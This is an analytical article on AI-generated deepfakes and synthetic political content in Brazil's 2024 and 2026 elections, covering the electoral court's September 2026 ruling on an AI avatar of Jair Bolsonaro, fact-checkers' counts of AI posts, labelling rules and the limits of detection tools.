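ITS Rio's *Guia IA + Eleições*, a guide for journalists covering the 2026 elections, concludes that the predicted mass use of deepfakes in 2024 did not happen. According to the guide, most disinformation still consisted of misleading cuts, missing context and invented stories, and fact-checkers and authorities could still verify the deepfakes that circulated.

Data Privacy Brasil reached a similar conclusion after monitoring platforms, news reports and fact-checks from 16 August to 31 October. It found isolated cases, most of which attracted little attention. Much of the AI used in campaigns was not deceptive. Council candidates used it to make cheap jingles, and Amaral's campaign ran a chatbot called Rita that answered voters' questions on WhatsApp. *New Analysis Reveals Scope of 'Fake News' Referencing or Produced by AI* (Tardáguila, 2024), an early analysis,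 had also found that few AI-related falsehoods in Brazil concerned elections.

The best objection is that researchers could not see private chats. DFRLab found cases mainly because somebody had publicly called them deepfakes, so it would tend to miss successful fakes, which people don't recognise. Researchers from DFRLab and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro warned before the vote that the spread of deepfakes would be difficult to measure (NetLab UFRJ, *Lessons from the pre-campaign*, 2024).

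How much this matters depends on what share of the deepfakes DFRLab found. If it found one in ten, there were about 780, still only one for every seven municipalities. If it found one in a hundred, there were about 7,800, or more than one per municipality. Nobody knows the true share, but it is probably much higher for fakes that reached many people, because candidates had good reason to denounce those publicly. Six paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms to say they were victims.

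ITS Rio is probably right that there was no wave of widely shared deepfakes, but there is much weaker evidence that few circulated among small audiences. In a town with a few thousand voters, a recording that reaches 300 people could change who wins the last council seat without any fact-checker noticing it. Sexual images are also likely to be undercounted, because victims who complain may draw more attention to them.

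ITS Rio was too optimistic about audio when it claimed that the deepfakes could still be verified. Fact-checkers could not determine whether the Fortaleza recording was real, even with a newsroom coalition, outside experts and several detection tools.

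## The AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro and the ruling of September 2026

In July 2026, Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party (PL) showed an AI-made video in which the former president endorsed his son Flávio. President Lula's Workers' Party (PT) and its allies asked the electoral court (TSE) to treat the video as a banned deepfake. On 1 September the court refused by four votes to three. It also adopted a narrower legal definition of a deepfake, about a month before the first round.

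### The video at the convention

The PL had been considering an AI version of Bolsonaro since the previous year. Jornal do Tocantins reported that after his imprisonment, party leaders looked for ways to campaign without him, such as putting cardboard figures of him at events and using AI to announce which candidates he supported. The AI idea reached the party's president, Valdemar Costa Neto. Some members opposed it, partly because candidates Bolsonaro did not support could copy it.

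By July 2026, Bolsonaro was under house arrest on humanitarian grounds while serving a 27-year sentence for the coup plot. Flávio then released an open letter from his father to Brazilians. On 17 July, Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge who oversees the sentence, ruled that Bolsonaro had broken its conditions. Moraes banned election-related visits until after the vote and barred Bolsonaro and anyone else from publishing his political or electoral statements in any medium. Flávio could not visit his father for 90 days.

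Eight days later, the PL confirmed Flávio as its candidate at the convention in the Pacaembu arena in São Paulo. The party and Flávio both streamed it live on YouTube. The PT (2026) described the scene and transcribed the video in a filing to the Supreme Court. Flávio told the crowd that his father was a victim of persecution and would hand him the presidential sash in January. The host then promised him three surprises, and an avatar with Jair Bolsonaro's face and voice appeared on the big screen.

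The avatar first told the audience that it was an AI simulation of Bolsonaro's image and voice. It said that an unjust decision had left him imprisoned and silenced. It then asked the audience to welcome "with open arms" his son Flávio, whom he had chosen to replace him, and ended with the words "the future is Flávio Bolsonaro President".

The video therefore disclosed its origin more clearly than most of the AI material in the 2024 campaign. Flávio's lawyers said it also carried visible watermarks. But the disclosure covered only the pictures and the sound. The script was in the first person, and viewers could not tell whether Jair Bolsonaro had written, read or approved any of it.

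The spoken notice was also easy to remove. Anyone who forwarded just the last ten seconds on WhatsApp would have sent a clip of Bolsonaro endorsing his son, with only the watermark to show that it was synthetic.

Nobody has measured whether the video won Flávio any votes. It probably won few directly, because most people watching a PL convention already supported the family, and Flávio had already been presenting himself as his father's choice.

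### Had Jair Bolsonaro agreed to it?

The PT reported the video to Moraes the next day. It argued that his order covered statements by third parties in any medium, so it applied even though software had produced the voice. The party also considered the video worse than the open letter, because it had reached a mass audience less than ten days after the order.

Moraes gave Bolsonaro's lawyers 48 hours to say whether he had authorised the video. *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (Souza, 2026) and a companion article reported that either answer was risky. If Bolsonaro had agreed, Moraes would regard it as a serious new breach that could send Bolsonaro back to prison. If he had not, Flávio and the PL had disobeyed the Supreme Court and might also have made an illegal deepfake.

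The lawyers answered that Bolsonaro had not authorised it and could not have, because the court's restrictions had cut him off from his son. They added that his sons had openly used his public image in politics since his presidency and that he had never objected, which they attributed to trust within the family. They thus avoided conceding that he had breached the order, but did not disown the endorsement.

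José Jance Marques, a lawyer who researches AI at the University of Brasília, told Correio Braziliense that nobody could have made the video without Bolsonaro's participation. He said cloning services require the person to read out phrases and codes live before they create a copy, and named HeyGen and ElevenLabs as the two main companies.

This is weak evidence that Bolsonaro took part, because other software can clone a voice from old speeches without anyone's permission. The records that commercial services keep of what their customers generate are more useful. According to Marques, both companies had recently signed an agreement to share information with the electoral court. If the PL used one of them, the court could have found out who made the avatar and how.

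Consent mattered for Moraes's order, but the electoral rules ban deepfakes even with the person's permission. Moraes confused the two issues when he described an illegal deepfake as one made without the person's express authorisation. If the video was not a deepfake under the electoral rules, the lack of permission was a matter for the Supreme Court and perhaps for Jair himself.

### The complaint and the earlier rulings

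The complaint to the electoral court came from the Brasil da Esperança federation, an alliance of the PT and two smaller left-wing parties, the PCdoB and the PV. The federation argued that the video was early electoral propaganda, because the official campaign had not begun, and that it broke the ban on using deepfakes to help a candidate.

Flávio's lawyers replied that the video did not ask for votes. They called the avatar a "technological puppet" and compared it to the paper figures and masks that campaigns have always used. The comparison holds on deception, since people in the arena knew that they were not watching Bolsonaro. It is weaker on the speech, because the avatar explained in Bolsonaro's voice why he chose his son, which a mask cannot do.

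Kassio Nunes Marques, the court's president, was also the judge in charge of the case. He had already told journalists that the use of AI could not be criminalised and that the technology was part of everyday life, which Souza took as a sign of how the case would go. It was unwise for a judge to say this about a dispute he was about to decide, even if many people would agree with him.

The court's most recent precedent favoured the federation. On 8 May 2026, according to a translated ruling by the TSE (2026), the judges unanimously rejected an appeal by Evandro Leitão, the PT politician who won the 2024 mayoral election in Fortaleza. His material used altered images and voices of international public figures to suggest falsely that they supported him. Judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva wrote the opinion and overturned a regional court's decision.

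In its filing to Moraes, the PT quoted a ruling by Cueva published that month, apparently the same one. The quoted passage held that altering digital content for electoral purposes is unlawful whether or not it could mislead voters. One of the party's own mayors had just lost a case under that rule.

In August, the PL complained to the court about a video posted by Lindbergh Farias, a PT congressman with about 727,000 Instagram followers. The realistic AI video, posted in June, showed a football match between "Lula's team" and its opponents, including Flávio. Its caption linked the Bolsonaro family to militias and organised crime. The PL said the video had no AI label and had received 30,600 views.

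On 14 August the court unanimously upheld an order by Judge André Mendonça to remove it (TSE, *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000*, 2026). Mendonça accepted that satire, exaggeration and football metaphors are normal in politics, but he objected to the combination of an attack on an opponent, realistic images and no label. He wrote that some viewers could be confused because the figures did not look like caricatures and people watch short videos quickly and without context.

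Mendonça ordered Farias to remove the post and not to publish the video again without a label. He refused the PL's request to automatically block copies across Meta's platforms, because this could also block journalism and legitimate criticism.

Judge Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the result but wanted a stricter rule. He considered it unlawful in itself to omit the label or to invent speech for the person shown, regardless of whether the invented speech could fool anyone or was meant to flatter the candidate.

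The judges disagreed about deepfakes before they ruled on the avatar. They were due to meet on 13 August to look for a consensus on AI, according to Imirante's *TSE se reúne nesta quinta em busca de consenso sobre IA* (2026), but they did not find one. Borges (2026), in *André Mendonça propõe amenizar entendimento de deepfake*, reported on 25 August that Mendonça had proposed a more flexible test for what counts as a deepfake. His opinion in the Farias case suggests where he would have drawn the line, since it depended on whether the images looked real enough to confuse people. On 27 August, the court scheduled the avatar case for 1 September, according to O Dia's *TSE pauta julgamento sobre deepfake de Bolsonaro para próxima terça* (2026).

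### The ruling of 1 September

Under the definition that the court adopted, AI-made or AI-manipulated content is a deepfake only if it meets two conditions:

1. It is realistic enough to simulate a real recording.
2. Its purpose is to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or statement of a person, whether living, dead or fictional.

The second condition is close to the existing ban, but the first is new, because the 2024 text covered even crude synthetic audio or video of a person if it helped or harmed a candidate. The legal journalist Kalleo Coura (2026), in *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição*, sums up the majority's requirement as realism and verisimilitude.

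The court also took three votes on how the ban applied to the convention. Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) gives the results:

| Question | Court's answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Does the deepfake ban apply outside electoral propaganda? | No | 5 to 2 |
| Does streaming a convention automatically make an endorsement early propaganda? | No | 4 to 3 |
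| Should the court grant the federation's request against the video? | No | 4 to 3 |

Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira joined Nunes Marques in rejecting the request. Cueva, Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha voted against them. Only Cueva and Azevedo Marques opposed limiting the ban to electoral propaganda.

News reports differ on some details. AP (2026) reports that the 5 to 2 vote was on the definition itself, while Meio News reports that it was on the limit to propaganda. Meio News is probably right, because it names the two judges who lost on that point. It also describes the failed request as urgent, while TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) reports that the judges refused to impose a fine.

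### Why the majority cleared the video

Nunes Marques did not need to decide whether the avatar was a deepfake. If the ban covers only electoral propaganda and the video was not propaganda, it was legal however realistic it looked.

He argued that the convention was a closed event even though the party streamed it on YouTube. *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (Abrão, 2026) reports that he distinguished between expressing support to party members and campaigning among voters. In his view, using AI at a convention also did not by itself prove an intention to get around electoral law.

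The majority's general rule about streaming is sensible. Parties hold conventions to choose candidates, so speakers naturally praise them. If streaming made every endorsement illegal, parties would have to meet in private or ban their allies from speaking. The court instead told judges to look at the content, language, audience and context.

Those four factors are harder to apply to this video. The context and much of the language favour Flávio, since the avatar spoke to the people in the room and asked them to welcome him. It never said "vote", and early propaganda normally requires an explicit request for votes. This is probably the best argument for the majority's result.

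The content and the audience support the federation's case. "The future is Flávio Bolsonaro President" names a candidate and an office, as a campaign slogan would. The PT also pointed out that thousands of people attended and that the recording stayed online on two YouTube accounts, one of them Flávio's. That is hard to describe as a closed event, since a party that wants to address only its members can choose not to stream.

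The decision also leaves a loophole that some PL members had feared the year before. Nunes Marques's published reasoning does not depend on Jair Bolsonaro having agreed to the endorsement, or even on the endorsement being true. Another party could have streamed its own convention with an AI-made Bolsonaro endorsing its candidate and used the same defence. A court might find on the facts that such a false endorsement was propaganda, but it would have to explain why the true one was not.

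Bolsonaro had appointed Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the Supreme Court, but Toffoli, who joined them, was Lula's appointee, so appointments alone do not explain the vote. Differences between the cases can also explain the different results for Farias and Flávio. Farias attacked an opponent on an open Instagram account without a label, while the avatar identified itself as AI and spoke at a party event. All three judges who later sided against Flávio had also voted against Farias.

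### The judges who disagreed

Azevedo Marques's opinion in the Farias case explains most of his disagreement with the majority. He argued there that voters should base their decisions on what is real, and that a synthetic speech is false because the conversation never took place. On this view, the avatar was unlawful even though it helped the candidate, and the disclosure could not make it lawful, because Bolsonaro had still not spoken the words.

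His rule would be much easier to apply than the majority's, because a judge would only have to ask whether the person really said the words, not estimate how realistic a video looks or how many voters might believe it. It would also protect people from relatives who put words in their mouths. But it treats an openly acknowledged simulation like a forged confession, although only the forgery gives voters false information about what somebody said.

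Cueva had taken a similar position in May, when he treated the ban as objective, meaning that it applies without proof of a risk of deception. But his opinion in the Leitão case also described the ban as applying to electoral propaganda. That case arose from a complaint about propaganda, so he did not need to decide whether the ban extended beyond propaganda, as he and Azevedo Marques evidently thought in September.

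Aranha's disagreement appears to have been narrower. She accepted that the deepfake ban covers only propaganda but still sided with the federation, so she presumably regarded the endorsement as propaganda. Her position would address the federation's complaint without extending the ban to all political content made with AI. It would also have avoided classifying a rally streamed from an arena as a closed event.

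### Applying the definition to other cases

The examples below illustrate the definition. The first two assume that a campaign publishes the material after the official start of campaigning on 16 August.

| Example | Could it pass for a recording? | Is it electoral propaganda? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A realistic avatar of a politician in an advert, with an AI label | Yes, apart from the label | Yes | Disputed, but probably banned |
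| An AI-made cartoon of a candidate in an advert | No | Yes | Allowed with a label, if it spreads no damaging falsehood |
| A good voice clone that a supporter sends to a private group | Yes | Usually not | Outside the deepfake ban |

The court did not clearly answer whether a labelled avatar like the one in the PL's video is a deepfake. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, wrote that the avatar "did not qualify" as one. AP, however, calls the video a deepfake that escaped punishment because it was not a political advert for the public.

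The case for a ban is that the definition depends on how realistic the content is, and a label does not make a face or voice less realistic. The electoral rules also treat the label and the deepfake ban as separate requirements. If a label exempted content from the ban, the ban would add little for campaigns that follow the rules.

The argument that a labelled video is not a deepfake starts from the word "simulate". A video that opens with a notice that it is artificial hardly simulates a real recording. Mendonça's order against Farias supports this reading, because it barred him only from reposting the realistic football video without a label. The full court upheld that order. But a campaign that relied on this reading would be taking a big risk, since a candidate who uses a deepfake can lose their registration or office.

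A label also does not help during the blackout around the vote, which applies whether or not the content is a deepfake.

A cartoon with a large head and a squeaky voice does not meet the realism condition, even if AI produced every frame. This is the clearest improvement on the old text, which on a literal reading covered even obvious parody. The campaign may now use the cartoon if it labels it and avoids false factual claims that could harm the election.

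A cartoon can still contain a deepfake. If the figure uses a perfect copy of the candidate's voice to confess to taking a bribe, somebody can save the soundtrack and share it as a leaked recording. The definition covers voices as well as images, so a judge would have to assess the sound separately.

A cloned voice in a private group meets the realism condition most easily, since a short voice message needs no convincing picture. But the ban is limited to electoral propaganda, and the propaganda rules generally exempt private messages, so a supporter who shares the clone with relatives is probably outside the ban.

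The result may change if a campaign made the recording and organised its distribution through hundreds of groups. That looks much more like propaganda than a conversation, but a complainant would have to prove who was behind it. Many regional judges had already refused to punish fakes in small WhatsApp groups in 2024, and the 5-to-2 vote gives them a stronger legal basis for doing so. The person imitated can still go to the police, though an investigation is unlikely to finish before the election.

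The limit to propaganda will probably matter more in the long run than the realism condition. Realism used to separate skilled forgeries from crude jokes, but realistic videos no longer take much skill to make, so that condition will exclude fewer and fewer fakes. Private messages will remain outside the propaganda rules however good the technology becomes.

Whether a video meets the realism condition also depends on which copy the judge watches. Strange lips or a badly drawn hand may be obvious in the original file but invisible in a small, compressed copy on a phone. The maker of a crude video could truthfully say that it was never meant to pass for a real recording, even though people in WhatsApp groups took it for one. The sensible approach would be to judge the version the defendant published and to hold anyone who deliberately degraded it responsible for the result.

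### The pending cases

On the day of the ruling, Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the decision could affect more than 50 election cases. These included cases about videos simulating political support and polls that did not exist. The definition affects these two groups differently.

Under the September definition, the judge has to decide whether a video could pass for a recording and whether it was propaganda. The typical case is a fabricated endorsement. A realistic clip of a famous politician backing a candidate, posted on the candidate's public account during the campaign, should still be illegal. Leitão would probably have lost under this definition too, because the court found that his material created a false impression of support. A party now has a much better defence for a clip it showed at its convention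 in July.

An invented poll may not be a deepfake. An AI-generated chart of false numbers does not imitate a person, so it fails the second condition however authentic it looks, although a cloned newsreader presenting the same numbers would meet it. The chart alone can still break the separate ban on fabricated content, so lawyers who had based a complaint entirely on the deepfake ban had a reason to add other grounds.

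The Farias case shows that a judge can do a lot without the definition of a deepfake. Mendonça relied mainly on the missing label, the realistic images and the attack on an opponent, and only Azevedo Marques also invoked the deepfake ban. The same reasoning would have worked after 1 September, so unlabelled AI attacks posted on public accounts remained fairly easy to remove. The ruling mostly helped people whose material carried a label, looked obviously artificial or was not propaganda.

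It is unclear how many of the 50 cases came out differently because of the ruling, or how consistently judges applied it before the runoff on 25 October. The court gave judges a common definition, which the regional courts had lacked in 2024. But both "realistic enough" and "electoral propaganda" leave judges a lot of discretion, and the court itself had just split four to three over whether a video shown in an arena and streamed on YouTube was addressed to voters.

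## AI-made posts in the 2026 campaign: what was counted, labelled and detected

The fact-checking agency Lupa counted 2,563 AI-made political posts in the 2026 campaign, and 57% of them had no AI label, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s Election Flooded With AI Fakes* (2026). Both camps used AI. In 2024 researchers had found only dozens of suspected deepfakes, so AI had become much more common in campaigning. But Lupa's count can't show what share of the election material Brazilians saw was made with AI, or whether that material changed any votes.

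### How Lupa counted the posts

Lupa's tracker, VigIA, covers posts from 16 August onward, when the official campaign began. The name combines *vigia*, Portuguese for a lookout, with IA, the Portuguese abbreviation for AI.

The agency collects suspicious posts and then checks whether they were made with AI. In the first 11 days of the campaign, it collected 314 suspicious items from social networks and messaging apps and found AI in 282, or 90%, according to Crítica's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026). The other 32 may have been genuine, manipulated without AI, or impossible to classify.

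Lupa classed most of the 282 as deepfakes, meaning artificial material that simulates the appearance, voice or identity of real people. The electoral court's legal definition of September 2026 requires realism but also covers fictional people, so Lupa's deepfake count is not a count of offences. For example, a crude animation of Lula could be a deepfake for Lupa but not for the court, and a realistic video of an invented voter could be one for the court but not for Lupa.

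Observatório IA nas Eleições, a separate project run by Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, counted AI-made political posts in the months before the official campaign. Its figures below come from *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório* (Balduino, 2026). Lupa's figures for late September come from Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026), and its figures for the eve of the runoff come from The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026).

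| Counted by | Period in 2026 | AI-made items | Without an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatório IA nas Eleições | 1 January to 16 August | 413 | almost two in three |
| Lupa | 16 August to 28 September | 920 | 60% |
| Lupa | 16 August to 24 October | 1,423 | 54% |
| Lupa, final total | whole campaign | 2,563 | 57% |

Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) reported that deepfakes again made up 60% of the items in the September count, or 554 of 920. The deepfakes included videos and images, according to *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (Bezerra, 2026).

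Totals like these depend heavily on what researchers choose to count. Lupa and FAAP, a São Paulo university, also studied February to June and identified at least 40 viral items. The observatory's total is about ten times as large for a period only 50% longer.

### Did AI-made posts become more common?

The increase in deepfakes since 2024 is almost certainly real. DFRLab found 78 confirmed or alleged deepfakes in the 180 days up to that year's runoff, or fewer than one every two days. Lupa's 554 posts came from 44 days, or about 13 a day, 29 times the 2024 rate. The comparison is rough because DFRLab counted incidents in thousands of local races, while Lupa counted posts and may have included the same video several times. But even if every deepfake in Lupa's count had appeared ten times, the rate would have nearly tripled.

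It is harder to tell what happened during the 2026 campaign itself. The live tracker added its first 920 items at about 21 a day and the next 503, up to the eve of the runoff, at about 19 a day, so it showed no acceleration. The final total is 1,140 higher than the tracker's count on the eve of the runoff, far more than the last day or two would be expected to add. Lupa may have finished checking a backlog of older posts, or used broader criteria for its final study.

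The Rio Times also reports that deepfakes rose sharply in the runoff. That could be true even if the total number of AI-made posts stayed level, since deepfakes are only part of that total. If there was a backlog, the live figures would also have understated the count for the most recent weeks.

The changes in labelling could have the same cause. If each count includes the one before it, about 44% of the posts added between late September and the eve of the runoff had no label, compared with about 61% of those added afterwards. Campaigns may have become more careless about labelling at the end. But unlabelled posts also take longer to classify, because they need an investigation, while the maker of a labelled post has already admitted using AI. A backlog would therefore consist mostly of unlabelled posts.

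### Who appeared in the posts and who made them

Lula was the most frequent target. Before the official campaign began, the observatory had found 112 items that artificially reproduced his image or voice, about one in four of its total, according to Bahia Notícias' *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA*. In the first 11 days of the campaign, he appeared in 115 items and Flávio Bolsonaro in 56. *A enxurrada de deepfakes de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro* (Caniato, 2026) reports that they were still the two main targets at the end of the first-round campaign.

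The observatory also found that Flávio and his party, the PL, led the misuse of AI before the campaign. *Flávio e PL lideram uso político de deepfakes na pré-campanha, revela levantamento* (Motta, 2026) describes them as adopting AI early, before the electoral court tightened its control of synthetic content.

Both findings suggest that more AI material worked against Lula than for him, but neither measures this directly. A sitting president attracts more mockery than a challenger, whoever produces it. A video showing Lula can also help a candidate he appears to endorse. A party that posts under its own name is also easier to count than anonymous supporters of its opponent.

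The observatory classified 250 of its 413 items, about 60%, as satire meant to ridicule a politician. Unlabelled satire may break the rules on AI, but it isn't meant to deceive people as a forged confession is.

At least 37 of the 282 AI-made items in Lupa's early count came from candidates' official accounts, and none of the 37 disclosed the use of AI. Lupa's founder, Cristina Tardáguila, pointed out that these accounts belonged to candidates and parties with a duty to inform voters, not to anonymous users. Such cases are the easiest for a judge because the judge already knows who is responsible.

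They were a minority, though. Ordinary users posted a large share of the 920 items in the September count, according to Portal iG's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026).

### False endorsements

Deepfakes that simulated support for a candidate were the most frequent use of AI in the first-round campaign and had millions of views, according to Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026). Fake endorsements are attractive because they need only a few seconds of speech from a familiar face, and viewers don't have to understand a policy or follow an accusation. The best-known AI endorsement of the year, the avatar of Jair Bolsonaro, was unusual because he had actually chosen the candidate it praised.

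Fact-checkers can often settle such a case by asking the person shown. This works less well when the person has a stake in the answer, or when supporters no longer trust a denial.

Genuine endorsements also came under suspicion. In August, a video of Lula supporting politicians from Ceará went viral because he seemed to have five fingers on his left hand, although he lost one in a factory accident as a young man. Projeto Comprova's *Vídeo de Lula com dez dedos gera discussão sobre uso de IA* (2026) reports that the video led people to question whether it had been manipulated with AI and fed conspiracy theories about a double.

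An extra finger is a typical AI error, because nearly all the hands a system learns from have five fingers. But a viewer who spots one can't tell how much of the video was artificial. A campaign might have generated the whole speech, or it might have used an AI tool to sharpen a real recording and not noticed that the tool had altered the speaker's hand. Only generating the speech would put a candidate at risk under the electoral rules.

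### Journalists, analysts and polls

Both camps used deepfakes of journalists and AI avatars of invented analysts, according to Capoccia (2026) in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*, written for the Italian fact-checking site Facta. Forgers had already faked *Jornal Nacional*'s presenters in 2022, but there was no real equivalent of the invented analysts that year.

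A deepfake of a real journalist uses that person's reputation, but the journalist can deny the video, complain to a platform and go to court. An invented analyst has no reputation, and no real person can deny the video. The maker has to rely on signs of competence that viewers know from television, such as a suit, a studio and a confident tone. A fact-checker can look for the analyst's employer, past interviews and publications. Finding none is good evidence that the analyst is invented, but the search takes longer than phoning a newsroom about a journalist.

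When the electoral court ruled on the Bolsonaro avatar, some of the cases still pending concerned fake polls. These are easier to check because Brazilian law requires pollsters to register an election poll with the electoral courts at least five days before publishing it. A chart without a registration number is suspect, however professional it looks. If a forger copies the number of a real poll, anyone can compare the chart's figures with the published ones.

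Neither check depends on whether AI made the chart. A forger can change the numbers in ordinary image-editing software in a few minutes, and a fake poll made that way would not belong in Lupa's total.

### AI characters

The most distinctive material of 2026 showed invented people. Daniel Cristiano, a Bolsonaro supporter who makes online videos, used AI to create *Dona Maria*, an elderly black woman who complained about the PT and the wider left in short videos. By April an Instagram account in her name had 730,000 followers, according to *How Pro-Bolsonaro Deep Fakes Have Fueled Disinformation Amid Brazil's Elections* (Panamerican Dispatch, 2026). A TikTok account had 261,100.

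The TikTok profile described the character as AI-generated and as "the voice of the Brazilian people". Viewers who read it knew she wasn't real, but she could still be persuasive because she spoke as a poor woman whom television ignores, and her complaints about corruption didn't depend on her being real. Rafaela Ferreira, a researcher at the Institute for Research on Internet and Society, told Panamerican Dispatch that the makers of such characters use stereotypes and social identities strategically. Ferreira thought the character's age added credibility because people tend to see older women as wise.

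The PT asked the electoral court to suspend the accounts, arguing that they anonymously spread false and decontextualised claims and supported particular politicians. The court did not order the accounts' removal, but TikTok and Instagram deleted the content. Cristiano immediately opened new accounts. Days before the runoff, Panamerican Dispatch found only two small TikTok accounts still reposting the videos, so the removals eventually worked reasonably well there.

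Another invented woman appeared to dance beside Flávio at his rallies, in videos that gained millions of views. She made no claim that a fact-checker could rate. The videos suggested that he had attractive, enthusiastic supporters, an impression a campaign might once have created by hiring models.

Other characters posed as ordinary voters. *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok*, an Aos Fatos article by Bortolon (2026), describes AI-made people saying how they would vote for president. These videos had 7.4 million TikTok views by 24 August. One invented voter has little influence, but dozens can make a candidate look more popular than he is among some group, such as nurses or evangelical women. Viewers may then change their idea of what people like them think.

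The electoral rules are unclear about whether campaigns can use these characters. The deepfake ban covers fictional people, so a realistic AI voter who supports a candidate in a campaign video appears to fit the court's September definition. But the rules also allow campaigns to communicate through labelled avatars. The difference may be that an avatar openly represents the campaign, while an AI voter is presented as an independent citizen, but the court has not made this distinction.

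### A false picture of a real event

On 13 October, 12 days before the runoff, Eduarda Campopiano posted on X an image of a black woman cleaning a street in São Paulo. Campopiano, a right-wing politician who had just won a seat in a state assembly, wrote that workers had to clean up on a Sunday after a large PT demonstration on Avenida Paulista. The post had 2 million views and no AI label.

The woman was AI-generated, but the demonstration had taken place, and according to Rafaela Ferreira, PT supporters had left graffiti. This makes the post awkward to correct, because when a fact-checker rightly calls the picture fake, Campopiano's supporters can reply that somebody still had to clean the street. The image added a specific victim to a real event and presented the conflict as one between black workers and white PT supporters.

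A photograph of a different cleaner on another day would have served the same purpose, but a reverse image search might have exposed it by finding an earlier copy.

The documented examples come mostly from Flávio's side, partly because Panamerican Dispatch set out to investigate pro-Bolsonaro fakes. Lula's supporters also posted fakes. The football video that the electoral court ordered a PT congressman to take down in August was realistic, unlabelled and aimed at Flávio.

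### What the missing labels mean

Some of the 57% of posts without labels probably did not need them. The duty to label falls on whoever is responsible for electoral propaganda, and some of these posts were probably political comment that did not ask people to vote for or against anyone. Some of the 43% with labels may still have been illegal, because a label does not make a banned deepfake lawful. Lupa measured how many posts disclosed AI, but a court would have to consider several more questions to decide whether each post was legal.

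The figure also covers only the original posts, not copies shared later. Apps such as Instagram and TikTok can display a label outside the video itself. If someone downloads the video and sends it on WhatsApp, the label may not go with it. A written or spoken notice inside the video remains unless somebody edits it out. The share of viewers who saw a label was therefore probably lower than the share of posts that had one.

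Even so, the labelling rule had some effect. More than a thousand posts in the final count disclosed AI, and many of their makers would have had little reason to do so without the rule. It appears to work best on people who don't mind admitting they used AI, such as campaigns releasing jingles or satirists using puppets, while someone forging a confession has the strongest reason to omit the label.

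### Why detection tools fail on forwarded copies

Detection software learns from large numbers of real and AI-made files to find differences that people can't see or hear. In pictures, these are often faint, regular patterns that the generating network leaves in fine detail such as skin and hair. In audio, they can be small irregularities in the frequencies of a voice.

Compression tends to destroy exactly this kind of detail. To shrink a photograph, the common JPEG format divides it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, *c*, to a multiple of a step size, *q*:

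stored strength = *q* × round(*c* / *q*)

The format uses large steps for the finest patterns because people barely notice when those patterns disappear. Suppose an AI system has left a trace with a strength of 6 in a fine pattern whose step size is 20. Dividing 6 by 20 gives 0.3, which rounds to zero and erases the trace. The picture looks the same on a phone, but the detector can no longer use that trace as evidence.

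Video compression does something similar, and also builds many frames by copying and shifting parts of neighbouring ones. WhatsApp normally compresses photos and videos before sending them. A file that goes from TikTok to a phone, then to WhatsApp and then to Facebook may lose detail at every step.

Filming a screen with a second phone makes a fake even harder to detect. The new file contains the second camera's own noise and blur, as well as reflections, so a program that looks for normal camera sensor noise could find it and wrongly treat the video as authentic. Re-recording also removes the original metadata, the information stored with a file that can record which tool made it.

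Some AI companies hide a watermark in the image or sound, spread across enough of it to survive moderate compression. This helps fact-checkers if the post was made with one of those companies' tools and they have software that can read the watermark. The absence of a watermark doesn't show that a post is authentic, because many tools don't add one.

Damage to the file can also produce false alarms, since blocky edges and smeared skin in a genuine video may resemble AI errors. The face detector that Anderson Rocha's team built was less accurate on low-resolution video than on sharp video. The researchers tested it on material whose origin they knew, while a newsroom receives clips that somebody may have cut, captioned and re-recorded.

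Fact-checkers should therefore treat a detector's score as a reason to investigate further. They should try to find the earliest copy, which usually has the most detail, and ask what other evidence would exist if the event were real. If a candidate had confessed at a rally, for example, hundreds of people would have heard it, and many of them could have recorded it on their phones. There may be no such evidence for a voice message of a private conversation, which is why audio remains the hardest case.

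### What the platforms did

Meta identifies photorealistic content that people create with its AI tools, so that users can see where it came from. It also has labelling policies for advertisements about elections and politics. In its guide on the TSE website, the company stresses that whoever is responsible for the propaganda must still tell voters about the use of AI.

That division of work is reasonable, but Meta knows a picture is AI-made without outside help only when somebody has used its own image generator. If the picture came from another company's tool, Meta needs metadata, a watermark, a detector or a user who discloses that it is AI-made, and each of these can fail for the reasons above. Most of the items Lupa counted in the first 11 days were on Meta's platforms, with 202 on Facebook and 62 on Instagram.

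This doesn't mean that Facebook had the biggest audience for AI fakes, because a list of items counts a post that nobody watched as much as one that went viral. The AI voters on TikTok alone had millions of views. Facebook may also be easier for fact-checkers to search.

Removal worked on individual accounts, but people could make new ones faster. Dona Maria's creator lost his followers and little else when he was banned, because he kept the character, the voice and the style. Losing 730,000 followers was still a real penalty, and he did not easily get them back, as only small accounts were left in October.

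YouTube offered candidates likeness detection, a tool that looks for a registered person's face in videos other people upload. The person can then review the matches and ask YouTube to take down the fakes. This is well suited to false endorsements because it doesn't depend on the victim or their supporters finding the video. Someone still has to separate the deepfakes from news clips and legitimate satire, which show the same face.

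Face matching cannot detect Dona Maria or an invented analyst, because there is no real person to register the face. It would also miss a cloned voice played over images that don't show the speaker's face. It runs on YouTube, so it cannot detect copies shared in WhatsApp groups.

### Why a count of posts is not a measure of influence

Nobody knows what share of the election posts people saw were made with AI. Lupa counted some of the AI-made posts, but the total number of election posts people saw is unknown, so thousands of AI-made posts could be a large share or a tiny one.

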